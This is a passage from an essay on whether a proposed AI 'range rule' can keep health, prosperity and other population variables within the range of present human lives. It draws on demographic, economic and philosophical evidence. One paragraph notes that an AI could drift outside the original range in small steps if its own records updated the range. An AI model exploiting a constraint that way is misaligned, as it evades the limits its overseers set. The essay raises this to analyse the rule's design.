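Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, also found that gains in life expectancy slowed overall from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight of the longest-lived countries. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, grouped people by birth year instead of using calendar years. Across 23 high-income countries, they forecast that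 gains for people born between 1939 and 2000 would be 37% to 52% slower than for people born earlier in the century. Much of the slowdown occurs because so few children now die that preventing more of these deaths would add little to life expectancy.

The case for a slowdown looks fairly good, but a slowdown doesn't show that there is a ceiling, and the forecasts concern people who are mostly still alive. Neither side's evidence covers how a powerful AI might affect ageing.

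For the range rule, the date of the reference set matters more than the exact slope. A national range fixed in 1840 would have ruled out nearly all this progress. With yearly updates, each record that people set without the AI's help would have extended the range and allowed others to reach the same level. But if records set through the AI's own work also counted, the updates would let it leave the original range in small steps.

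The oldest age that people reach is also rising, but slowly, according to work by the demographer John Wilmoth described in Scientific American's *Pushing Life's Limits*. In Sweden, the highest age at death rose from about 101 in the 1860s to about 108 in the 1990s. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, had the longest documented life.

World life expectancy is also well below the present records. It was 73.3 years in 2023, according to the WHO estimate quoted in *Public health round-up*, and could rise by more than 13 years before reaching that of Japanese women in 2016.

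### The lifespans of the richest Americans

National averages mix rich and poor people, so they are weak evidence of whether the same people have both long lives and prosperity. In *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001–2014*, the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues (2016) linked tax records to death records for Americans aged 40 to 76. The data contained 1.4 billion observations, each covering one person in one year. They ranked people by household income against others of the same age and sex, estimated death rates at each income level, and extrapolated to older ages. They generally used income from two years earlier, to reduce distortion from people whose earnings fell because they were dying.

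| Expected age at death for a 40-year-old | Poorest 1% | Richest 1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 72.7 | 87.3 | 14.6 |
| Women | 78.8 | 88.9 | 10.1 |

In the reference life table, a 40-year-old can expect to live to about 89.3. The richest American women come within half a year of that, so one group within a country has nearly achieved a combination that no whole country has. This strongly supports the modest version of premise 2, since long life and prosperity do occur together in large numbers of people.

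The gap in life expectancy between rich and poor also widened. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy in the richest 5% rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 for women. In the poorest 5%, it rose by 0.3 years for men and hardly at all for women.

Japanese women live nearly as long on average as the richest 1% of Americans, though very few of them have comparable incomes. This is evidence that a population can live nearly that long without enormous incomes, even though Americans' life expectancy kept rising with income all the way up the distribution.

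### What money and medicine would copy

This doesn't show that money made the rich live longer. People with more education tend to earn more and smoke less, and a healthy childhood helps people earn more and live longer. Chronic illness can also keep someone's income low for decades, and a two-year delay in the data does little to correct for that.

Among the poorest quarter of Americans, life expectancy varied by about 4.5 years between the best and worst areas, which suggests that something besides income matters. Chetty and colleagues found that poor people lived longer in areas where fewer of them smoked, but found no significant correlation with access to medical care or local income inequality. These are correlations between areas, so they don't establish causes.

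Premise 2 claims only that such lives exist, so selection is no objection to it, but selection does weaken the inference from those lives to everyone else's. A person who receives a rich person's income without the schooling, habits and health that usually come with it combines these circumstances in a new way. The best precedent for that person is someone who became rich by chance.

Lotteries make some people richer by chance. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after they won or might have won a large prize. They compared large-prize winners with matched players who had the same chance of winning, so the differences in how much people won were due only to luck. They registered their analysis in advance, which limited their freedom to pick the most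 striking results afterwards.

Winners were more satisfied with their lives. An extra $100,000 after tax raised satisfaction by about 0.037 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ). If satisfaction follows a bell curve, that moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st or 52nd. If the effect also grows in proportion to the prize, $1 million would move them to about the 64th. The gain lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading, and much of it seemed to come from satisfaction with personal finances.

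The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. In an earlier study of Swedish lottery players, *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (2016), the same three economists and Björn Wallace found no evidence that winning affected adults' risk of death or use of health care, apart from a possible small fall in their use of mental health drugs. They could rule out an effect on deaths over ten years even one-sixth as large as the difference in death rates between richer and poorer Swedes would suggest.

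In Sweden, at least, most of the link between wealth and survival seems to come from something that giving money to adults does not provide. But Sweden has public health care and little extreme poverty. The same money could do far more for someone who cannot afford food or a doctor, and money received in childhood might also have a different effect.

For the range rule, the lack of obvious harm matters more than the small size of these benefits. The rule is meant to guard against the possibility that prosperity stops going with a good life when it arrives in an unfamiliar way. The winners' prosperity did arrive that way, and years later they were somewhat more satisfied and apparently no less healthy. This is better evidence than the contentment of people who grew up rich, although the prizes reached only a few players at a time.

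No single medical treatment can give people good health the way a lottery can give them wealth. A vaccine can protect a poor child about as well as a rich one. But Hay and colleagues attribute 57.4% of the years people now spend in poor health to a group of mostly chronic conditions that includes low back pain, depression, anxiety, age-related hearing loss and falls. People without these problems often owe their health to luck or constitution, so they may have had no treatment that could be given to others.

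An AI might find a new drug that keeps a patient free of depression for sixty years. That patient would have the same measured health as someone who was never depressed, but the drug's effects on the rest of the patient's life would still be unknown, because nobody would have taken it for that long before.

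## Whether everyone can have what some people have

Any passenger on a crowded train may get the last seat, but only one can. The argument needs Premise 3 to avoid a similar mistake about health and prosperity. The premise holds that everyone could have both at once without pushing another valued variable out of range. The people who have them now live among others who do not, so their lives show that each person could have them, but not whether everyone could at the same time.

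### Outcomes that depend on other people

Statisticians who study cause and effect have a notation for this difference. Suppose there are n people, and let zᵢ be 1 if person i receives some benefit, such as prosperity, and 0 otherwise. Let Yᵢ be how that person's life then goes. If Yᵢ depends only on what person i receives, it can be written Yᵢ(zᵢ), and each person has two possible outcomes. If it may depend on what everyone receives, it is written Yᵢ(z₁, …, zₙ). Each person then has 2ⁿ possible outcomes (Hu, Li and Wager 2021, *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*), which is 1,024 for a group of ten.

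The no-interference assumption is that

Yᵢ(z₁, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ) for every person i and every way of distributing the benefit.

*Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele and colleagues, 2015) quotes a 1958 version, by the statistician David Cox, of the assumption that treating one person does not affect another person's outcome. Researchers often rely on this assumption when they analyse experiments, but they know it can fail. *Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of vaccines, where a person's chance of infection may depend on how many neighbours have been vaccinated.

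When we observe a prosperous person today, we see Yᵢ with zᵢ at 1 and most of the other z's at 0. Nobody has observed Yᵢ(1, 1, …, 1), the outcome when everyone is prosperous. Under the no-interference assumption, both equal Yᵢ(1), so the best-off lives would be direct evidence about a world where everyone is prosperous.

Hu and colleagues also discuss a simple model from research on whether farmers buy insurance after a training session. The decision depends on whether the farmer attended and on the share of the farmer's friends who did. A version for prosperity is

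Yᵢ = a + b·zᵢ + c·sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of other people who are prosperous. Comparing prosperous people with their poorer neighbours reveals only b, because sᵢ is nearly the same for both. Going from a world where nobody is prosperous to one where everyone is would change each person's outcome by b + c. If b is 10 and c is −10, prosperity is a great advantage to anyone who has it alone and worthless once everyone has it. If c is positive, the comparison with neighbours understates what universal prosperity would do.

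In the model, the lives of the best-off would change too. If a tenth of people are prosperous now, extending prosperity to the rest changes the lives of that tenth by 0.9c, although they receive nothing themselves.

Premise 3 can hold even if other people's prosperity changes a person's life a good deal. It fails only if this interference takes something people value outside the range of present lives.

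### Goods that depend on others lacking them

The economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional if their value to one person depends on how they compare with what others have. Examples include a house on an otherwise empty beach and a degree that impresses employers because few applicants have one. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he compared the competition for such goods to a crowd where everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. In the model above, c equals −b for a purely positional good.

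Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, had already made a similar distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others. He thought that absolute needs could soon be met, but that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living.

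Some goods are more positional than others, meaning that their value depends more on what other people have. The economist Robert Frank has used thought experiments to argue that many people would accept a smaller house if it were bigger than their neighbours' houses, but would not accept a shorter holiday even if it were longer than their neighbours' holidays. Health seems closer to the holiday, since a toothache hurts just as much when everyone else has one.

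Universal prosperity would take high rank away from some of the people who now have it, since not everyone can be richer than most others. But it need not give anyone a rank outside the range people already occupy. If all incomes were equal, everyone would be in the middle, where many people already are. Ordinary residents of rich countries already have both prosperity and middling rank, at least by the standards of the people around them. Their lives are better evidence for premise 3 than the life of the richest person in a poor village. They may even be better evidence than the lives of the lottery winners, who may have gained some of their extra satisfaction from being richer than their friends.

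### Comforts that rest on cheap labour

A household with a full-time cook, a cleaner and a driver uses about 120 hours of other people's work a week. A household of two adults who each work 40 hours supplies only 80. Not every household could therefore have this much help, even if nobody grew food or built houses. No rise in income can remove this limit, because it comes from the number of hours in a week.

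People with better options would stop doing such work for low pay long before that limit was reached. Someone who relies on a cook earning $3 a day would have to pay much more or cook for themselves. Clothes and food from low-wage countries would also cost more, unless the people making them became more productive.

These losses are real, but they mainly affect a way of living that most prosperous people do without. The middle classes of rich countries use washing machines for the work that laundry maids did for the rich in 1900. Keynes expected people in an age of abundance to do more for themselves than the rich of his day did, and to be glad to have small tasks to do.

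A powerful AI might provide every household with the equivalent of several servants. Some people already live in that much comfort, but the arrangement producing it would be new. For example, the lives of people raised by human nannies are weak evidence of what life would be like for a child with a mechanical one.

### Energy

Physical resources can also run short when everyone uses what a few use now. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020), in *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, estimated the final energy needed to give everyone a decent material standard of living in 2050. Final energy is energy as it reaches the user, such as electricity after losses at the power station. The researchers listed the goods and services such a life requires and added up the energy needed to provide each one.

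Their standard allows 15 square metres of living space per person in a household of four, 50 litres of clean water a day, and between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Every household has a fridge-freezer and a laptop, and everyone has access to schools and health care. Meeting this standard takes 15.3 gigajoules (GJ) of energy per person per year. For the whole world, that is 149 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules), over 60% less than the world was using when they wrote.

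This estimate depends on highly efficient technology everywhere, including replacement of the world's housing. With more generous consumption and less advanced technology, the figure rises to about 40 GJ per person. Models built from lists also tend to underestimate, as the researchers acknowledge, because it is easier to omit an item than to count it twice.

Their model also assumed that nobody would consume more than they needed. Millward-Hopkins (2022), in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*, relaxed that assumption. His updated total for 8.5 billion people was 125 exajoules, and he found that it would rise to 269 if inequality within countries were closer to today's level. Everyone would still reach the decent minimum, and the extra energy would go to people who consume more than that. If the population were also 10 billion and technology only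 as good as the best now in use, the total would reach about 460 exajoules, somewhat more than the world uses now.

Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, compared such requirements with actual consumption.

| Final energy per person per year | World average |
|---|---|
| Minimum for decent living | 22 GJ |
| Average needed if inequality within countries stays as it is | 43 GJ |
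| Actual use (2015 data) | 55 GJ |

The world as a whole uses enough energy for everyone to live decently, even without reducing inequality within countries. But half of the countries studied fall short. In India, for example, a decent minimum would be 20.5 GJ per person. Because some Indians use much more than others, the national average would have to be about 38 GJ for the poorest tenth to reach that minimum, but the actual average is 17 GJ.

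A decent standard of living is well below the prosperity of the best-off. Average energy use exceeds 200 GJ per person in the United States, Canada, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates. If everyone used that much, the world would need nearly four times the energy it uses now.

Prosperity may not require nearly so much energy. Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* reports an estimate that the present world average of 79 GJ per person, shared equally, could bring everyone close to the health and happiness of the most prosperous countries. (That average is probably higher than the 55 GJ above because it includes energy lost before it reaches users.) However, the estimate comes from comparing countries, and every country with such results trades with others. A country can use little energy at home because another country makes its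 steel. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag avoid this particular problem by counting the energy that goes into imports.

Energy supply is an instrumental proxy, because people who worry about high energy use mostly worry about its effects, such as a warmer climate, and these depend on the source. According to the 2020 study, official projections put non-fossil energy in 2050 at about 130 exajoules under existing policies, close to the 149 needed in the study's model. Energy therefore seems to be no obstacle to ending poverty, though it would be one to giving everyone a North American way of life with present technology, because the resulting pollution could push the climate, and much that depends on it, out of range.

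### Larger and older populations

Longer lives make a population larger. If annual births and death rates stay constant for long enough, the population settles at annual births multiplied by life expectancy. Raising world life expectancy from 73.3 years to the 86.9 years of Japanese women in 2016 would eventually make the population about 19% larger, with no change in births. In Millward-Hopkins's model, an increase of roughly that size, from 8.5 to 10 billion people, adds 18% to the energy needed for decent living.

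The population would also be older. Japanese women who reach 65 can expect another 24.2 years, so at most 28% of the years in an average life come after that age. In a population with constant births and those death rates, up to 28% of people would be over 65, compared with about a tenth of the world's population today.

Births would probably decline, since birth rates have fallen in the countries that became healthy and prosperous. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the last, after four generations there would be less than a third as many births. Each family could be ordinary, because many people now have one child or none, but the population would shrink and age in a way that the world as a whole has not experienced.

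Rich countries with few children can recruit nurses and care workers from poorer countries that have more children. Someone aged 90 in a prosperous country today may therefore have care that would be harder to arrange if every country were as old and as rich. This doesn't put such lives out of reach for the rest of the world, because many 90-year-olds now get by with little help. But giving everyone a long and comfortable life may require new ways of providing care, and that gives people a reason to want the change to happen slowly.

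### Protection that spreads

Interference can also help. In 1916 the physician Ronald Ross described what he called dependent happenings, events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, writes his basic relation as

λ = c × p × P.

Here λ is the rate at which a susceptible person becomes infected, c is the number of contacts that person has per unit of time, p is the chance that a contact with an infected person transmits the disease, and P is the share of people who are infected. Vaccinating a person lowers p for them, and vaccinating many people also lowers P, which reduces the risk for unvaccinated people too. If P falls to zero, nobody catches the disease, however many contacts they have.

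Halloran separates these effects by comparing populations. In an invented example, one town has no vaccine and in another 80% of people are vaccinated.

| Share of people infected | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Town without the vaccine | 20% | |
| Town with 80% vaccinated | 4% | 1% |

The direct effect in the second town is 3 percentage points, the difference between its unvaccinated and vaccinated people. The indirect effect is 16 points, the difference between unvaccinated people in the two towns. The total effect of being vaccinated in a largely vaccinated town is 19 points, the sum of the two. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* gives the general formula for this sum.

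Comparing vaccinated people in the second town with their neighbours would show a benefit of 3 points but miss the other 16. For infectious disease, the argument from the best-off therefore underestimates what is possible. The healthiest people alive today can still catch infections from others, and would be safer if everyone shared their protection.

The one exception is an unvaccinated person in the second town, who has a low risk of infection and no risk of side effects. For a mild disease, that may be the best position of all, but it exists only because other people accepted the vaccine. Someone searching carelessly for the best-off people could take such people as models and recommend that everyone skip the injection.

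Protection spreads much less for chronic conditions such as back pain and hearing loss. Curing one person's back pain does little to reduce a neighbour's, so the no-interference assumption is roughly right for these conditions, apart from the effects on population and on the supply of care.

### Cash in Kenyan villages

Prosperity can spread too. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, tested this in a poor rural area of western Kenya with about 300,000 people in 653 villages. GiveDirectly, a charity that one of the researchers co-founded and chairs, gave more than 10,500 poor households about $1,000 each, roughly three-quarters of a recipient household's annual spending. In the twelve months when the most money was given out, the transfers equalled about 16% of the recipient villages' annual output.

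The researchers randomised in two stages to see how the money affected people who did not get any. They divided the villages into 68 groups and assigned each group to a high or low level of transfers. They then chose villages at random to receive money, two-thirds of those in the high groups and one-third of those in the low groups. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof received the money, about a third of all households. The researchers could then compare households that received nothing but had different amounts of money arriving nearby.

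About eighteen months after the transfers began, annual spending, adjusted for local prices, was $339 higher in households that received the money and $335 (13%) higher in neighbouring households that did not. Both estimates are imprecise. A study that compared recipients only with these neighbours would have missed most of the benefit.

The neighbours had not borrowed more, run down their savings or received significantly more in gifts. Most of their extra income came from wages. The recipients spent most of their money nearby, so local shops and workshops sold far more, and these businesses also spent more on wages. Hourly wages seem to have risen too, although that estimate is uncertain. Higher hourly wages would have benefited workers but raised costs for employers who relied on cheap labour.

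Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the transfers were largest. The researchers suggest this was because local businesses had spare capacity. The average business outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour, so a shopkeeper or grain mill owner could serve more people without hiring anyone or buying another machine.

They also estimated a multiplier, the total increase in the area's real output over 29 months divided by the amount transferred. Two methods gave 2.6 and 2.5. Their average has a standard error of 1.39, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. There is fairly good evidence that the multiplier is above zero and weaker evidence that it is above one.

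Egger and colleagues found no significant harm to the neighbours' psychological well-being, health or safety from crime. If prosperity were mainly a matter of having more than others, people who watched a third of the village receive a windfall should have felt worse. But the neighbours' own incomes also rose, which may have hidden some envy.

Like the no-interference assumption, the researchers' theory distinguishes between what a household receives and what others receive. They write a household's welfare as vᵢ(Tᵢ, T), where Tᵢ is the money the household receives and T is what other eligible households receive. The experiment is direct evidence that T affects welfare, and in these villages the effect was positive.

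The Kenyan study is much weaker evidence about the whole world. The money came from donors abroad and was less than 0.1% of Kenya's output, so the villages could buy things from elsewhere without giving anything up. The world as a whole has no outside donors. If the money comes from richer people, they have less to spend, and if a government prints it, prices may rise. Egger and colleagues warn that a national programme might not have similar results. Spare capacity also runs out eventually, and cities may have less of it.

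Household spending rose only from about $1.60 to about $1.80 per person per day, far below the World Bank's $28 standard of prosperity. The experiment therefore supports the limited claim that one poor household's gain need not be another's loss. Making everyone prosperous would require the world to produce much more, which a transfer alone cannot achieve.

### Keynes's advance guard

Keynes used the argument from the best-off long before anyone applied it to AI, and it made him gloomy. Writing during the Depression, he predicted that the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought that, barring major wars and a large increase in population, humanity would by then have solved its economic problem, or nearly so, and people would have to find out what to do with their freedom.

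He looked for evidence among people who were already free of economic worries. He called the wealthy "our advance guard", sent ahead to explore the promised land. He thought most of those with a private income and no duties or ties had failed disastrously. He also cited the wives of well-off men in England and the United States, who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing to replace them. Evolution had fitted people for the struggle to survive, and he dreaded what would happen when that struggle ended.

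This is a serious challenge because it accepts premise 2 but reaches the opposite conclusion. If the lives of the best-off people are evidence that universal prosperity would be good, their boredom and unhappiness must count as evidence against it.

Keynes's evidence is weakened by selection, because he chose wealthy people without occupations, and many wealthy people have one. The wives he mentioned lived in a society that kept women out of most professions, so their unhappiness may have come more from that exclusion than from wealth. The lottery winners, who were somewhat more satisfied years later, are a better test of what money does by itself.

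Another answer came from Keynes, who was sure that with more experience most people would use abundance quite differently from the rich of his day. They would share out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week, and moral attitudes would change once wealth no longer brought much social standing. This answer depends on interference, since it assumes that other people's wealth and leisure affect what it is like to have your own. An idle heir in 1930 had few friends who were free on weekdays, but in a society with leisure for all, his friends would be free too. A defender of universal prosperity can use this reply only by giving up the claim that the best-off already show what it would be like.

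The question is still open, because no society has yet had both the wealth and the free time that Keynes described. Basu (2024) judges that Keynes's prediction of leisure was far off. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* adds that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the later gains in productivity.

### Purpose without people in need

Doctors, aid workers and people who care for sick relatives often find purpose in helping. That purpose depends on others being ill or poor, so universal health and prosperity would remove some of it. Keynes likewise thought that it would remain reasonable to work for other people's economic benefit after it stopped being reasonable to work for one's own, and that duties to neighbours would change once most people had enough.

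Keeping people sick to give doctors something to do would be perverse, and few doctors would want it, because a good doctor wants patients to recover. Many people also find purpose elsewhere, in raising children, in friendship or in making things, so a life without needy people to help is within the range of lives people already live. Prosperous people would still lose friends, quarrel and grieve, and would need one another's help.

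The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a world where technology can do everything better than people can. Paid work would be pointless there, and so might much of the effort people put into their hobbies and families. Bostrom suggests that people could still set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games, and that some purposes would survive because people want certain things done by a particular person. For example, someone may want a friend to visit on their birthday, rather than a machine that looks like the friend.

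The loss of purpose comes from machines taking over all useful effort, and people could be healthy and prosperous without that happening. A range-preserving AI would also have to count useful activity among the things people value, which would give it a reason to leave some of the work to them. Nobody yet knows how much purpose people would lose if serious need ended, since all the purposeful lives observed so far have been lived in a world with plenty of serious need.

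### Which benefits can reach everyone

Protection from infectious disease passes the test most easily, because each person who has it makes others safer. Relief from chronic illness also passes, if societies can care for more old people. Ending extreme poverty passes too, because the world already uses enough energy for it, and the Kenyan results suggest that poor people's gains can help their neighbours.

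Whether everyone can be prosperous depends on what prosperity means. If it means a secure home, good medicine, education and free time, the main requirement is more production with less pollution, and no one has to be poor for others to have these things. But it is impossible for everyone to hold high rank or for every household to have a staff of human servants. Everyone could use as much energy as people in the richest countries do only if cleaner technology replaced what those countries use now.

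This affects which people the AI should use as examples. A nurse or an electrician in a rich country, with a typical local income and modest energy use, is a better example than a billionaire. Even that life depends partly on cheap imports and on workers from poorer countries, so the AI would still have to check what happens as more people live that way.

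## Which population variables people value in themselves

Premise 4 is that the things people value for their own sake are features of individual lives. This seems to hold for disease prevalence, which probably matters only as a count of sick people. It is less certain for equality or the survival of languages. If people value those for their own sake, a world where every life is within the human range could still have lost something they value.

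### Holding every life fixed

A way to test whether people value a population variable in itself is to hold every individual life fixed, change only the variable, and ask whether anything is lost. If nothing is lost, the variable matters only as a proxy for how individual lives go.

This fixed-lives test works for some global properties. Suppose a flood destroys the only recording of a dead language, in a vault that nobody would ever have opened. The flood changes nobody's life. Someone who still thinks it did harm values the recording, or the language, for its own sake.

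The test does not work for rates and averages, because they are calculated from individual values and cannot change while all those values stay the same. For example, a population's disease rate cannot fall while each member's illnesses stay the same.

Adding healthy people to a population lowers the prevalence of a disease. Suppose 100 million people in a world of one billion are sick, so the prevalence is 10%. If another billion people, all healthy, lived on a distant planet, the prevalence among everyone would be 5%. Curing half of the sick would also bring it to 5%, but only the cure would help anyone who is ill. This suggests that people care about the sick rather than the rate.

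Average lifespan gives a similar result. If everyone here lived for 80 years and an equal number of people elsewhere had 70 good years each, the overall average would be 75. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on a case like this, in which the extra people have lives worth living and affect no one else. Parfit found it hard to believe that their existence made things worse. The case doesn't fully isolate the effect of the average, since the value of the extra lives could hide a loss from the lower average, but few people would regret those lives for lowering it.

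Another way is to change lives only for the better and ask whether anything is worse. Temkin calls "the Slogan" the claim that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for no one in any respect. Anyone who accepts the Slogan has a general defence of premise 4, because a population variable could then matter only through its effects on someone. Temkin thinks many economists rely on the Slogan when they say it would be irrational not to help some people if nobody else would lose.

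He rejects the Slogan himself, partly because of proportional justice, the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. A world where murderers are as happy as saints may seem worse in one way than a world where the murderers are less happy, even though it is worse for nobody.

Parfit's Non-Identity Problem is another difficulty for the Slogan. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, so after a large change in policy, different people are soon being born. If the policy gives later generations poor lives, it isn't worse for them, since without it they would never have existed. Most people still think the outcome is worse.

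Ending malaria would also change who is born. After a few generations, almost no one would exist in both the world with malaria and the world without it, so there would be almost no lives to hold fixed. The test would have to compare how good the lives are, regardless of who is living them.

### Smallpox

Smallpox is the clearest case of a disease rate falling below its historical range. In 1967, when the WHO intensified its campaign, there were probably 10 to 15 million cases a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

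Hardly anyone regarded having zero cases as a loss. A few writers objected that people should not deliberately exterminate any form of life, even a virus. But their concern was for the virus, which can survive in a freezer without making anyone ill.

One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia hold the official stocks of the smallpox virus in sealed vials, and governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy them. This debate comes close to a real fixed-lives test, because the sealed vials make no difference to anyone's life. If people valued the virus for its own sake, that should have been one of the main reasons for keeping it.

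The dispute over whether to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus has mostly been about consequences. Supporters of keeping them say that researchers need live virus to develop drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests in case smallpox returns. Supporters of destroying them say that the virus could escape or be misused. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox that came from a laboratory there.

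Destroying the official stocks might not remove the danger. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox at a US government research site. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered by post. The WHO's member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the stocks.

Eradicating smallpox did cause some indirect harm. Smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, a related disease, but countries stopped routine vaccination once smallpox was gone. As immunity declined, mpox became more common. This harm falls on the people who catch mpox, so it is not an exception to premise 4. But it shows that an unprecedented rate can be a reason to look for side effects, even if nobody values the rate itself.

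### Equality, priority and having enough

Universal health and prosperity could reduce inequality below any level on record, so it matters whether people value equality for its own sake. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarians. Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself. Deontic egalitarians object to it for some other moral reason, usually that it is unjust, and they think there is injustice only if someone has done wrong.

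Premise 4 is false if telic egalitarians are right. Parfit separates this view from concern about inequality's effects by imagining a Divided World in which two halves of humanity don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic. The numbers below measure how well off people are, and each extra unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it.

| | One half | Other half | Average |
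|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal world | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Equal world | 140 | 140 | 140 |

The inequality here cannot cause envy or give anyone power over others. People who prefer the equal world because of its equality must therefore hold the telic view, that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit adds that this view naturally covers everyone who ever lives, so it would be bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people today. On that version, universal prosperity would make the living more equal but widen the gap between them and the dead.

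Parfit's levelling-down objection is that telic egalitarians have to regard some disasters as in one way an improvement, even though they help nobody. For example, if half the population is blind and a disaster blinds everyone else, the inequality disappears. Many people find it absurd to call that an improvement in any way.

Telic egalitarians can reply that equality is only one of their values, and that the disaster makes the world much worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this defence, arguing that a moral theory also has to be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

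Temkin accepts the implication. He thinks undeserved inequality is unfair and unfairness is bad, so the world where only half are blind is worse in that respect. He argues that the objection gets much of its force from the Slogan, and that people who reject the Slogan to defend proportional justice cannot use it against equality. This is a good reply to anyone who thought the objection was decisive, but it does little to persuade people who simply see nothing good in blinding the sighted.

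Parfit offers the priority view as an alternative. On this view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, regardless of how they compare with others. He likens the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

A common way to write the priority view is to give an outcome the value

g(y₁) + g(y₂) + … + g(yₙ),

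where g rises with a person's well-being, but more slowly the better off they are. Each term depends on one life, so the priority view is compatible with premise 4. If g is the logarithm, the unequal world scores slightly higher, since 100 × 200 is more than 140 × 140. If g(y) is −1/y, which gives more priority to the worse off, the equal world scores higher. Someone can therefore prefer the equal world without valuing equality at all.

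Temkin finds the priority view plausible but does not consider it a form of egalitarianism, since it approves of huge gains for the best-off if nobody else loses. He also thinks a society with people at levels 1,000 and 2,000 is more unequal than one with people at levels 10 and 20, because the gap is larger. If the two groups in each society are the same size, the Gini index is about 0.17 in both societies, so an AI that used it to measure inequality would miss the difference that matters to him.

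The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1980s that it matters whether people have enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, with only forty units available. If each person got four units, everyone would die, but eight people could be saved by giving them five units each.

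Having enough is a feature of a person's life, so Frankfurt's view also fits premise 4. Its main difficulty is saying how much is enough, and why someone just below that level should count so differently from someone just above it. But it avoids a problem that Crisp (2003) raises for the priority view in *Equality, priority, and compassion*. The priority view can favour a small benefit to someone already well off, such as better wine for a millionaire, over a much larger benefit to a billionaire, even though the millionaire's claim does not seem urgent.

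Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Anderson, care mainly about equal social relations, in which nobody has to grovel or live at another person's mercy. Thomas Nagel makes a similar suggestion, that equality helps people in a society have the right kind of relations with one another. Parfit replies that on this view the relations are valuable and equality is only a means to them.

A relation such as living at a landlord's mercy involves more than one person, but it is also part of the tenant's life, so it cannot change unless at least one life changes. Premise 4 can therefore accommodate much of what these philosophers value, provided the AI's list goes beyond health, income and happiness to include variables such as how far a person depends on someone else's goodwill.

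If universal health and prosperity brought an unprecedented fall in inequality, telic egalitarians would welcome it, and none of the other views would treat it as a loss in itself. People who enjoy high rank would lose something, but their rank is a feature of their own lives. So premise 4 may well be false for equality without giving anyone who values equality a reason to keep disease or poverty.

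Deontic egalitarians might still object to how the AI hands out its benefits. Parfit quotes the philosopher David Gauthier, who sees nothing wrong with natural inequalities but thinks that a distributor of natural assets should make the shares as equal as possible. Unlike nature, an AI that decided who received a cure would be a distributor.

### Ways of life and languages

Cultural diversity is more of a problem, because prosperity may reduce it and many people would regret that. Parents who want their children to do well at school and find work in a city often raise them in a national language. Linguists consider roughly two-fifths of the world's about 7,000 languages endangered.

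Premise 1 does little to protect this diversity. If everyone lived like one contented electrician in Osaka, each life would be within the human range, but only one way of life would remain.

Suppose two islands have no contact with each other or anyone else. In one world both islands share a way of life, and in the other each has its own. Everyone's life is equally good in both worlds, and the islanders can't benefit from their differences by trading or learning from each other. Some people would still prefer the world with two ways of life. They seem to value diversity for its own sake, although it's hard to be sure they have set aside its usual benefits.

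When a language dies, many of the losses occur in individual lives. Grandparents may be unable to talk freely with their grandchildren, descendants may miss songs they cannot understand, and linguists lose evidence about how languages work. These losses would be absent if all the speakers gladly raised their children in another language and nobody ever regretted it. People disagree about whether anything bad would then have happened. Those who think so must reject premise 4.

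### Raising or lowering a variable

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. If someone thinks that raising some variable would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level is better than those on either side. Most levels of most variables aren't the best available, so without an explanation there is reason to suspect bias.

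Opposition to lowering disease rates does badly on this test. Someone who wanted to keep malaria at its present rate would hardly want more of it, and would have trouble explaining why the present rate is best. Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to length of life. The US President's Council on Bioethics had expressed doubts about much longer lives but said it would not favour shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the council thinks either raising or lowering the maximum lifespan would be bad, it should give a reason to think the present maximum is right.

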